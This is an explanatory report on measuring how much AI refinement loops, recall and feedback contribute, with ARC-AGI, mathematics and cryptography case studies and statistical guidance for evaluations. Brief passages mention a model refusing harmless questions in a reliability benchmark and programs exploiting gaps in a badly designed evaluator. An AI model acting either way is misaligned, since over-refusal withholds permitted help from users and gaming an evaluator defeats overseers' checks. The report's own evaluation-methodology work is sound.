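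The comparison is demanding in one respect, because the baseline leaves out people who failed. But it ignores how much thinking goes into each action. Astra could reason at length between actions, while people had about 20 minutes per game and nowhere to write notes. Astra's run cost about $315 per game, whereas ARC Prize paid participants about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one completed. The result therefore shows that Astra needed little experience of a game to learn it, but not that it learned cheaply.

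The prompt did not give the rules of these games, so Astra had to work them out from play. In its notes on one game, it recorded the lengths of movable parts and planned a sequence such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2". In a separate test where it could run code, it wrote a program to navigate a maze, then added rules for combat and moving guards as it met them. Another of its programs compared its predictions with what the game did.

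A model's skill at the ARC-AGI-3 games could still come partly from practice on similar ones. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper warns that developers could train models on large numbers of synthetic games in the same style. Comparing two harnesses cannot reveal such training, because the training would help the model in both. Under the standard harness, OpenAI's scores rose from 0.43% with GPT-5.5 to 62.7% with Astra within months, and outsiders cannot tell how much of the gain came from a better general ability to learn.

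### Results at the end of 2026

Newer models still depend heavily on what the harness preserves. These are the ARC-AGI-3 scores that Faisal reports for December 2026:

| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | Not given |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The ranking depends on the harness too. Fable 5.2 leads under the standard one, which may mean that it writes better notes for itself.

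The offline contests guard against leaks more strictly, because the systems run without internet access and the private games and puzzles never reach a model developer's servers. Yi-Chia Chen's system scored 91.25% on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, compared with 24.03% for the previous year's winner. The company Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56%. These scores are hard to attribute to remembered answers, but the systems could still have practiced on similar puzzles. The 2025 winner relied heavily on synthetic training puzzles.

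*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another offline system, which scored 87.22 on ARC-AGI-2 and 75.56 on ARC-AGI-3 on the contests' public leaderboards. For the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, independent agents write and test programs, and a refiner inspects and revises their answers. For the ARC-AGI-3 games, each agent tests its ideas with short bursts of actions and keeps files of confirmed rules, rejected ideas and reusable code. The system does not train on the test games, so it can store what it learns about them only in those files or in the model's current context. Frieder attributes the scores to many design, training and computing choices together and does not single out refinement.

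## What have long loops achieved where no answer was on record?

In 2026, AI systems working for days or months found a serious weakness in a proposed cryptographic standard, set records for elliptic curves and, with a mathematician's guidance, proved the Riemann hypothesis. They could not have recalled the answers, because nobody had found them yet. But the published accounts do not report how the same models perform in a single attempt, or in as many fresh attempts as the loop made, so it is unclear how much refinement contributed.

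### What an unsolved problem rules out

A private benchmark protects against recall only while its answers stay secret. An open problem has no answer to leak, so a system that solves one must have produced at least part of the solution itself.

A system working on an open problem can still draw on published work related to it. The missing proof may be a short step from a known theorem, or a standard method from one field may work in another. Testing on open problems therefore rules out recall of a verbatim answer or a remembered fix, but not the influence of familiarity or general skill. Open problems are a weaker control when the task is to beat a record, since a system might recall the record-holding construction and improve it slightly.

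### The Erdős problems that GPT-5 had not solved

The control also fails if somebody has already solved the problem. Thomas Bloom runs a website that tracks many of the thousands of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. In October 2025, OpenAI's Kevin Weil announced that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on 11 others. Bloom replied that "open" on the site meant only that he did not know of a solution. GPT-5 had found the solutions in existing papers, and Weil deleted the announcement. The search was useful because it found papers Bloom had missed, but it was not evidence that GPT-5 could solve the problems.

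Anyone who credits a model with a new result therefore first has to search the literature for it under other names and in neighbouring fields, ask specialists, and test whether it follows quickly from a published theorem. They should also check what the model could read during the run. The model may have recalled or looked up a paper from before its training cutoff, but it could only have looked up a later one.

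No search can prove that an earlier solution doesn't exist, but one is less likely to have been overlooked if many specialists have worked on the problem. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) describes such a case, the unit distance problem, which concerns how many pairs of points in a flat arrangement can be exactly one unit apart. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had found a counterexample to Erdős's 1946 conjecture about it.

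### Evolving a population of programs

Evolutionary code search suits problems where a computer can score any proposed answer. The best-known examples are two Google DeepMind systems, FunSearch (2024) and AlphaEvolve (2025). As *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) explains, AlphaEvolve keeps a population of programs, each of which encodes a possible solution. The search works as follows:

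1. A person supplies a description of the problem, a simple starting program and an evaluator that scores each program's output.
2. The system selects some of the better-scoring programs and puts them in a language model's prompt.
3. The model writes changed versions of them.
4. The evaluator scores the new programs, and the system returns to step 2 with the enlarged population.

Suppose the task is to fit five non-overlapping circles into a square with sides of length 1 so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. A first program might place five circles in a row, each with a radius of 0.1, for a score of 0.5. A revised version might put four circles of radius 0.25 in the corners and a fifth in the gap between them. The fifth has a radius of 0.25 × (√2 − 1), or about 0.10, so the score rises to about 1.10. Later versions would start from this layout, or from a lower-scoring one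 that leaves more room for improvement.

FunSearch used this approach to find 512 points in a particular eight-dimensional grid with no three in a line. The largest set known before then had 496 points, so nobody could have recalled the new one, and a computer can check it in moments.

People do more in such projects than start the program. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months discovering the hidden constraints and scoring rules that would guide it to valid solutions. A badly designed evaluator can reward programs that exploit a gap in the rules, just as weak tests can in programming benchmarks.

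### The same budget spent on simpler search

Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, tested whether evolutionary search outperforms simpler methods on the same budget. They spent $20 per method on each of nine mathematical problems from AlphaEvolve. The first method was ShinkaEvolve, an open-source evolutionary system. The second, blind resampling, generated independent programs and kept the best. The third generated programs in batches and showed the model a random selection of earlier programs that had run successfully, regardless of score. All three used Gemini 2.5 models, whose training cutoff came before AlphaEvolve's release.

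These are the results for four of the problems, with AlphaEvolve's own results for reference:

| Problem | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Blind resampling | Shown earlier programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total radius of 26 circles in a square (higher is better) | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |
| Spheres touching a central one in 11 dimensions (higher is better) | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |
| Smallest triangle among scattered points (higher is better) | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
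| Bound in an uncertainty inequality (lower is better) | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |

Blind resampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems, and the batch method did so on six. The batch method beat blind resampling on four, lost on two and tied on three, so showing the model its earlier work brought at most a modest gain. Because of the cost, the researchers ran ShinkaEvolve only once per problem, and luck may explain some of the smaller differences.

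On the sphere problem, all three low-budget search methods fell far short of AlphaEvolve's 593. AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more expert knowledge in its instructions, so the gap does not show that evolution itself made the difference.

The way people set up a problem often mattered more than the search method. When the researchers reformulated the uncertainty inequality to cover a wider class of functions, all three methods reached 0.3482. Under the old formulation, search had improved the previous record only from 0.3523 to 0.3521. The prompt also mattered. ShinkaEvolve reached its published circle-packing score in all three runs with its usual prompt, which gives the best known result and hints about promising layouts, but in one of three with a plain prompt.

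Blind resampling also beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of the ten ALE-Bench optimisation problems tested, with 50 programs per method. Gideoni and colleagues cite more expensive experiments by Tsoukalas and others, costing hundreds of dollars each, in which a very simple pipeline was competitive with AlphaEvolve at finding proofs of open theorems.

Other matched-budget studies compare one evolutionary system with another. *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports beating ShinkaEvolve and another open system on six of nine problems, and *TurboEvolve* (2026) reports better results for the same spending on model calls. Such comparisons can show which design is better, but not whether either design does better than fresh attempts.

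### Two attacks on ciphers and signatures

HAWK is a digital signature scheme (a method of proving who sent a message) designed to withstand quantum computers. It had survived two years of expert review as a candidate for a US standard. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how Claude Mythos Preview found an attack that halves HAWK's effective key size. For the smallest version, the attack reduces the expected number of operations needed to recover a key from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The Hacker News (2026) reports that HAWK's team confirmed the weakness and withdrew the scheme.

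HAWK's security depends on a lattice, a regular arrangement of points in many dimensions. Earlier researchers had proved that efficiently finding a certain kind of symmetry in the lattice would make an attack possible, but they had not shown whether this could be done. Mythos Preview reviewed the literature, ran computational experiments and found such a symmetry, which the attack used. The work took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000.

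Several copies of the model worked together in the harness. One rejected the key idea as infeasible, while another pursued it and made it work. They exchanged messages until both agreed that the attack was effective. The success may have depended on this exchange of criticism, or it may have come from a second agent trying an idea that the first had dropped. The human operator was not an expert in lattice cryptography and mostly advised on things like how to keep track of ideas and which software libraries to use.

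Anthropic's other main result concerns AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. AES-128 scrambles its input in ten rounds, and researchers often study versions with fewer. Mythos Preview made the best known attack on a seven-round version 200 to 800 times faster, though the attack remains far from practical. It produced about a billion tokens while doing so.

The model's written reasoning from the key session shows iterative refinement. The model read earlier agents' findings and criticisms, proposed and rejected several ideas, found one that worked, tested it by computation and wrote a report for later agents to build on.

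Anthropic calls this discovery almost entirely autonomous. No human contributed a technical idea, but people repeatedly kept the loop from stopping or drifting. In the first runs, Claude concluded that existing attacks could not be improved and stopped. A researcher told it that models needed more prompting because they assumed the task was impossible, and Claude rewrote its harness to search for new ideas. The researcher then set the seven-round target and intervened three more times, when Claude was pursuing easy attacks or proposing to switch to another cipher. These interventions may have mattered as much as technical advice would have, because the model tends to quit early.

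The HAWK attack is also easier to check than the AES attack. Anyone can run it against a small key and see whether it succeeds. The AES attack requires too much computation to run, and two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct.

### Record curves and the Riemann hypothesis

An elliptic curve is the set of solutions to an equation such as y² = x³ + Ax + B. Mathematicians look for points on it whose coordinates are fractions. They can use some of these points to construct others, and the curve's rank is the number of independent starting points they need to generate infinite families of solutions. Before August 2026, the record was held by a curve of rank at least 29.

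Bischoff reports in *AI steals mathematicians' record for most complicated curve* that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and the cryptographer Ava Howell used an internal version of Claude to find curves of rank at least 30 and at least 31 within days. Their prompt was relatively simple, but both already knew the field well. A simple prompt can also start a very long search, since a computer can test huge numbers of candidate curves.

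Epoch AI's *Elliptic Curves over ℚ of Large Rank* had listed a rank of 30 as a challenge for AI, in the hope that success would require a useful new idea. The searches found new curves, but their main method was already in the literature. They used a technique that Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006, according to Quanta Magazine's *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (2026).

In October, the rank record rose to at least 32. *Rank ≥ 32* (2026) credits Elkies, Zev Klagsbrun and Samuel Li and lists 32 independent points, so anyone can check the claim without knowing how they found the curve. Quanta describes the searches behind the recent records as AI-assisted, but the record page does not separate the software's work from the mathematicians'.

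The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, involved more human guidance. The mathematician Alpöge worked on it with Claude for months. Alpöge reports steering the work towards an analogy with a simpler problem, after which Claude supplied technical steps in areas that Alpöge had not mastered.

Alpöge released the proof on November 20, 2026, in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes checks of all 17 million lines. The files compiled without errors, and the theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms, which rules out hidden assumptions. A separately written checker also accepted the proof, so a bug in Lean's own checker is unlikely to explain the result.

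Five days later, a group at Anthropic used Claude to produce a version about 220 times shorter, with 76,000 lines. Rubinstein confirmed that it proves exactly the same statements. This was a revision of finished work, and Lean would have rejected any shortcut that broke the argument.

The proof is new, but it relies on a large body of published mathematics, which Rubinstein has begun to catalogue. The computer checks establish that the conclusion follows, whatever mix of recall, reasoning and human direction produced the steps. They cannot show how many approaches failed before this one succeeded.

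### The missing count of attempts

When a system succeeds after a long and expensive effort, the success alone doesn't show whether it needed to learn from its failures. Suppose a $1,000 run has a 2% chance of solving a problem. A hundred fresh runs would cost $100,000, about as much as the HAWK attack, and would have about an 87% chance of at least one success. Another problem might be impossible to solve in a fresh $1,000 run but solvable if each run builds on the last. A report that the system succeeded after spending $100,000 would fit both cases.

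Fresh runs with the same budget would help to tell them apart, as would a record of every problem a developer tried, including the failures.

The number of prompts is a poor measure of how many attempts a model made. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that Quanta contrasted Alpöge's months of guided work with 377 results that OpenAI released in October, most of them from a single prompt. This suggests that people gave little guidance during those runs. But a model can make and discard many attempts after one prompt, and a developer can submit the same prompt many times.

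Quanta Magazine's weekly column *Transformation* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI released AI proofs of a 1979 conjecture by Leslie Valiant within hours of each other in November 2026. The conjecture implies that no efficient algebraic method can compute a quantity called the permanent for large tables of numbers. Two successes make a single lucky run a less likely explanation, but we can't calculate a success rate without knowing how many attempts each company made.

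## How can one experiment measure refinement and recall together?

An experiment can measure refinement and recall together by giving an agent each task in a familiar and an unfamiliar form. The agent tries each form one-shot, with blind resampling, and with real feedback. Comparing the methods shows what refinement adds, and comparing the forms shows what familiarity adds. The results also show whether refinement helps more on the unfamiliar form. No published study seems to have tested all six conditions.

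### The six conditions

A crossed design can measure refinement and recall together by testing every method on every form of the task. The familiar form might be a public bug-fixing task as published, and the unfamiliar form the same bug in a disguised repository. The model, hidden tests, safeguards against leaks and rule for choosing a final answer stay the same throughout. Blind resampling and feedback get matched budgets. Each run starts in an empty workspace, because an agent that had solved one form could reuse that work on the other.

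The scores give three main quantities:

- The feedback effect is the score with feedback minus the score with blind resampling, on the same form of the tasks.
- The familiarity effect is the score on the familiar form minus the score on the unfamiliar form, with the same method.
- The interaction is the feedback effect on the unfamiliar form minus the feedback effect on the familiar form. It is positive if feedback helps more when the task looks unfamiliar.

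Existing experiments cover parts of this design. In the disguised-repository study, Chen and colleagues compared familiar and unfamiliar forms but had no one-shot or blind-resampling condition. İşcan compared blind resampling, real feedback and a placebo, but only on undisguised tasks.

Disguising a task may make it harder. To account for this, researchers can also disguise tasks newer than the model, as Chen and colleagues did. This doubles the number of conditions from six to twelve.

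### A hypothetical example

Suppose an experiment starts with only two methods, one-shot attempts and a refinement loop, and produces these invented scores:

| | One-shot | Refinement loop | Gain from the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar form | 60% | 80% | 20 points |
| Unfamiliar form | 45% | 75% | 30 points |
| Familiarity effect | 15 points | 5 points | |

The loop adds 10 points more on the unfamiliar form, and the familiarity effect shrinks by the same 10 points. It is tempting to conclude that feedback makes up for two thirds of what the agent loses when it cannot rely on recall. But the loop also had more attempts, so the conclusion depends on what blind resampling would have scored. Here are two invented possibilities:

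| | Blind resampling, familiar | Blind resampling, unfamiliar | Feedback effect, familiar | Feedback effect, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | 70% | 55% | 10 points | 20 points |
| Case B | 78% | 73% | 2 points | 2 points |

In case A, extra attempts add 10 points on both forms, so the whole interaction comes from feedback. In case B, extra attempts add 18 points on the familiar form and 28 on the unfamiliar one, and feedback adds almost nothing. Case B could happen if the agent finds the right file in a disguised project only on some tries. If blind resampling had scored 82% and 77%, feedback would have slightly lowered the score on both forms. The one-shot and loop scores are the same in all these cases.

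Recall and refinement could be related even if the interaction is zero, because two opposing effects could cancel out. Error messages from the original project might trigger recall of the published fix, which would increase the gain on the familiar form. Feedback might also make up for missing knowledge on the unfamiliar form and increase the gain there.

### Why the scale matters

Percentage points are a poor measure of improvement near the top of a scale. In the example, the loop could add at most 40 points on the familiar form but 55 on the unfamiliar one. It added 20 points on the familiar form (50% of the possible gain) and 30 on the unfamiliar one (55%), so by that measure it was almost equally effective on both.

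A common alternative is log-odds, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. For a success rate p,

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p)).

| | One-shot | Refinement loop | Gain from the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar form | 0.41 | 1.39 | 0.98 |
| Unfamiliar form | −0.20 | 1.10 | 1.30 |
| Familiarity effect | 0.61 | 0.29 | |

The loop still helps more on the unfamiliar form, but its gain there is about 1.3 times its gain on the familiar form, instead of 1.5 times. The familiarity effect shrinks by about half instead of two thirds.

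The choice of scale can reverse the result. If a loop raised scores from 90% to 97% on familiar tasks and from 60% to 75% on unfamiliar ones, the unfamiliar tasks would gain more in percentage points (15 against 7) but less in log-odds (0.69 against 1.28). Researchers should choose the scale before they see the results and publish the score for every condition. Some interactions remain under any change of scale, such as when feedback raises the score on one kind of task and lowers it on the other.

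Log-odds calculated from average scores also hide differences between tasks. A mixed model handles this by giving each task its own difficulty:

log-odds of success = task difficulty + method + form + interaction.

CAISI tested statistical models of this general type on results from 22 language models and three benchmarks. It found that the statistical models measured uncertainty more efficiently than simpler methods and gave useful estimates of each question's difficulty.

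### How much results vary between runs

Because every condition uses the same tasks, researchers can compare methods task by task, which removes much of the noise from differences in task difficulty. With one run per condition, the standard test is McNemar's, which uses only the tasks where one method succeeds and the other fails.

In İşcan's experiment on 290 task-model pairs, blind resampling solved 25 pairs that the model failed when shown only its failed program, and the reverse happened with 7. If the two methods were equally good, each of these 32 pairs would be as likely to favour one as the other. The chance of at least 25 favouring blind resampling would be

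p = Σ C(32, k) / 2³², summed from k = 25 to 32,

or about 0.001. Blind resampling and real feedback tied overall, but İşcan stresses that the tie is not evidence that they are equivalent. Showing equivalence requires enough data to rule out any difference larger than a margin set in advance.

Agents can also get different results on the same task under identical conditions. In *One Run Is Not Enough*, Renor (2026) ran a small coding agent based on Gemma 4 31B twice on 48 tasks without changing anything. The agent solved 25 tasks the first time and 28 the second, and the outcome changed on 9 tasks.

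Renor tested whether an agent solved more tasks when it was reminded of its last finding after the harness had cut older material from the conversation. On the first 48 tasks, the agent solved 29 with reminders and 25 without, a gain of 8.3 percentage points. On 50 new tasks, it solved 18 with reminders and 23 without, a loss of 10 points. Over all 98 tasks, it solved 47 with reminders and 48 without. Neither the gain nor the loss was statistically significant, but a researcher who stopped after the first 48 tasks could easily have reported a promising gain.

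A rough formula gives the smallest difference that such a test can reliably detect:

smallest detectable difference ≈ 2.8 × √(d / n),

where n is the number of tasks and d is the share of them on which the two conditions disagree. The factor of 2.8 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance threshold. This chance is the test's power. With Renor's disagreement rate of 19%, the smallest detectable difference is about 18 points for 48 tasks and 12 points for 98.

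Running each condition several times reduces this noise. In *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), Princeton University researchers recommend running every task multiple times, and they use five runs themselves. But extra runs cannot show how the agent would do on other tasks, so at some point the budget is better spent on adding tasks.

Treating five runs of one task as five separate tasks makes a result look more certain than it is. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that typical evaluations report standard errors 40% to 60% too small. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives formulas that account for both paired comparisons and groups of related questions.

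Another option is the bootstrap, which draws tasks at random from the experiment, allowing repeats, and keeps all the results for each task together. It recalculates the interaction from that sample and repeats the process thousands of times. The middle 95% of the values form the interval. If many tasks come from the same software project, the bootstrap should draw whole projects instead, because an agent that can recall one part of Django can probably recall others.

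### Why the interaction needs more tasks

An interaction is harder to detect than an average effect because it is a difference between two noisy differences. If both are equally noisy, the interaction's standard error is twice that of their average. Detecting an interaction as large as the average effect therefore takes four times as many tasks as detecting the average effect, and detecting an interaction half that size takes 16 times as many.

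In the hypothetical example, the average gain from the loop is 25 points and the interaction is 10. Suppose that tasks only the one-shot attempt solved make up 5% of all tasks on each form. To match the example's scores, tasks only the loop solved must then make up 25% on the familiar form and 35% on the unfamiliar one. If the gains on the two forms vary independently from task to task, about 18 tasks give an 80% chance of detecting the average gain. The same chance of detecting the interaction takes about 450 tasks, nearly all of SWE-bench Verified. An interaction of 5 points would take about 1,800.

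The number would be lower if the loop tended to help with the same tasks in both forms. But the more useful comparison, between feedback and blind resampling, may involve smaller effects. Before the main run, İşcan calculated that its two main comparisons had a 72% and an 83% chance of detecting effects as large as those in an earlier experiment. For effects half that size, the chances were between 16% and 38%. *evalci* (2026) describes standalone software for this kind of calculation, including simulations for models that tend to succeed on the same tasks.

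Six conditions also allow 15 pairwise comparisons, and some may look significant by chance. Researchers can limit this by naming the main comparison in advance and applying a stricter threshold to the others. *Separating Memory and Workflow Effects in Predicting Individual Answers* (2026) did this in a crossed experiment on 1,768 tasks, with one main comparison and 99.375% intervals instead of 95% ones for seven others, including the interaction. In that study, "memory" meant stored information about a person, not recall from training. The study generated every answer anew under one protocol and sealed the answers before grading.

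### What to report

A score from any of the six conditions is hard to interpret without these details:

| Detail | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Attempts allowed and used | A loop that stops at its first success may use far fewer than its limit |
| Input, output and reasoning tokens | Prompts that contain failed programs and feedback are longer than fresh ones |
| Money spent | Token prices differ, and critic models and test runs add costs |
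| Reasoning budget | A single answer may already contain refinement |
| Harness version, tools and limits | A tight limit can turn unfinished work into a failure |
| Feedback shown and its source | Results from the grading tests may reveal missing requirements |
| Training cutoff and task dates | They show which tasks the model could have seen |
| Rule for choosing the final answer | Choosing with hidden tests gives a score that the agent might not reach alone |
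| Rule for choosing tasks | Tasks chosen because a model failed them tend to improve on a second try |

The form of the task can change token use as much as the method does. The full disguise raised GPT-5.4-mini's average input on SWE-bench Verified from about 66,000 tokens to 234,000, although each run still counted as one attempt. A token limit based on the familiar form could therefore stop many disguised runs early and exaggerate the familiarity effect.

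Feedback can also crowd out other information. In Renor's experiment, the reminders and the tools for them added about 2,000 tokens to every request, so the harness started cutting older material sooner.

Researchers should check that every task is solvable in their own setup. At first, only 37 of Renor's 129 tasks passed their tests with the gold patch. Adding missing software raised the number to 68, and installing versions that suited each project's age raised it to 105. The remaining 24 would have counted as failures under every method, making any real effect look smaller.

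Governments have begun to publish guidance on running and reporting evaluations. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends recording the reasoning effort, the model provider, the number of trials and the rule for combining them, as well as keeping full logs and reporting uncertainty. Agent evaluations are outside its formal scope, but it says many of the same practices apply to them and refers readers to other documents, including a guide by CAISI. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* presented a draft of that guide for public comment in January 2026.

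The Network also advises researchers to adjust prompts and settings on different tasks from those used for the final score. Otherwise, a carefully tuned loop could beat an untuned baseline partly because its settings fit the test tasks. The Network suggests starting with 70% to 80% of the tasks for tuning and 20% to 30% for the final test, but says that the absolute number of tasks in each set matters more. With a benchmark of 500 tasks, that split would leave only 100 to 150 for the test, far too few to detect the 10-point interaction in the example. Such an experiment should tune on a small set and keep most tasks for the comparison.

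### Success once and success every time

All the scores so far count a task as solved if one run succeeds, but many users need an agent that succeeds every time. The measure for this is pass^k, the chance that all of k attempts are correct. With c correct attempts out of n,

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k).

If an agent succeeds in five of six attempts, its pass@4 is 1, because any four attempts include a success. Its pass^4 is 0.33, because only 5 of the 15 possible sets of four attempts contain no failure.

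*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) used both measures on 544 questions that people find easy. The questions form 136 families of four, in which the names, order or layout change but the reasoning stays the same. Models answered each question six times, without tools. The last column gives the chance that a model answers all four questions in a family correctly four times each.

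| Model | Single attempt | At least one of 4 correct | All 4 correct | All 16 in a family correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 97.0% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 95.3% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 94.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |

Small differences on a single attempt become large ones when a model has to succeed 16 times. Opus 5.5 trails Astra by 6.6 points in the first column and 29.4 in the last, although about 4 points of that gap come from Opus refusing to answer some harmless questions. The scores probably understate reliability on everyday questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of their test models got wrong.

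The results also show whether failures are random. If Astra had a 2.2% chance of failing on every question, it would get all 16 attempts in a family right only about 70% of the time. It actually did so 92.4% of the time, which means its failures are concentrated on a few questions that it nearly always gets wrong. Across all 18 models tested, consistent failures and occasional ones each accounted for about half of the shortfall in the last column.

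Familiarity can cause consistent failures too. In an estimated 8% of wrong answers, the model solved the well-known version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise instead of noticing the detail that had changed. A crossed experiment could therefore find that familiarity lowers performance on some tasks.

More reasoning mainly improved consistency. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high increased its score for all 16 attempts from 63.1% to 80.5%. At both settings, the model got at least one of the 16 attempts right in every family. Reporting only whether any attempt succeeded would have missed this gain.

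To measure a refinement loop's reliability, researchers should repeat the whole loop, counting all its revisions as one run. Suppose two loops each solve 80% of tasks in a single run. The first always solves the same tasks, so its pass^4, the share of tasks solved in all four runs, is 80%. The second has an 80% chance on every task, so its pass^4 is only 41%. If success can be reliably recognised, allowing up to four fresh runs per task would raise the second loop's score to 99.8% but leave the first's at 80%. The first loop needs new information or a better method to solve the tasks it always fails.
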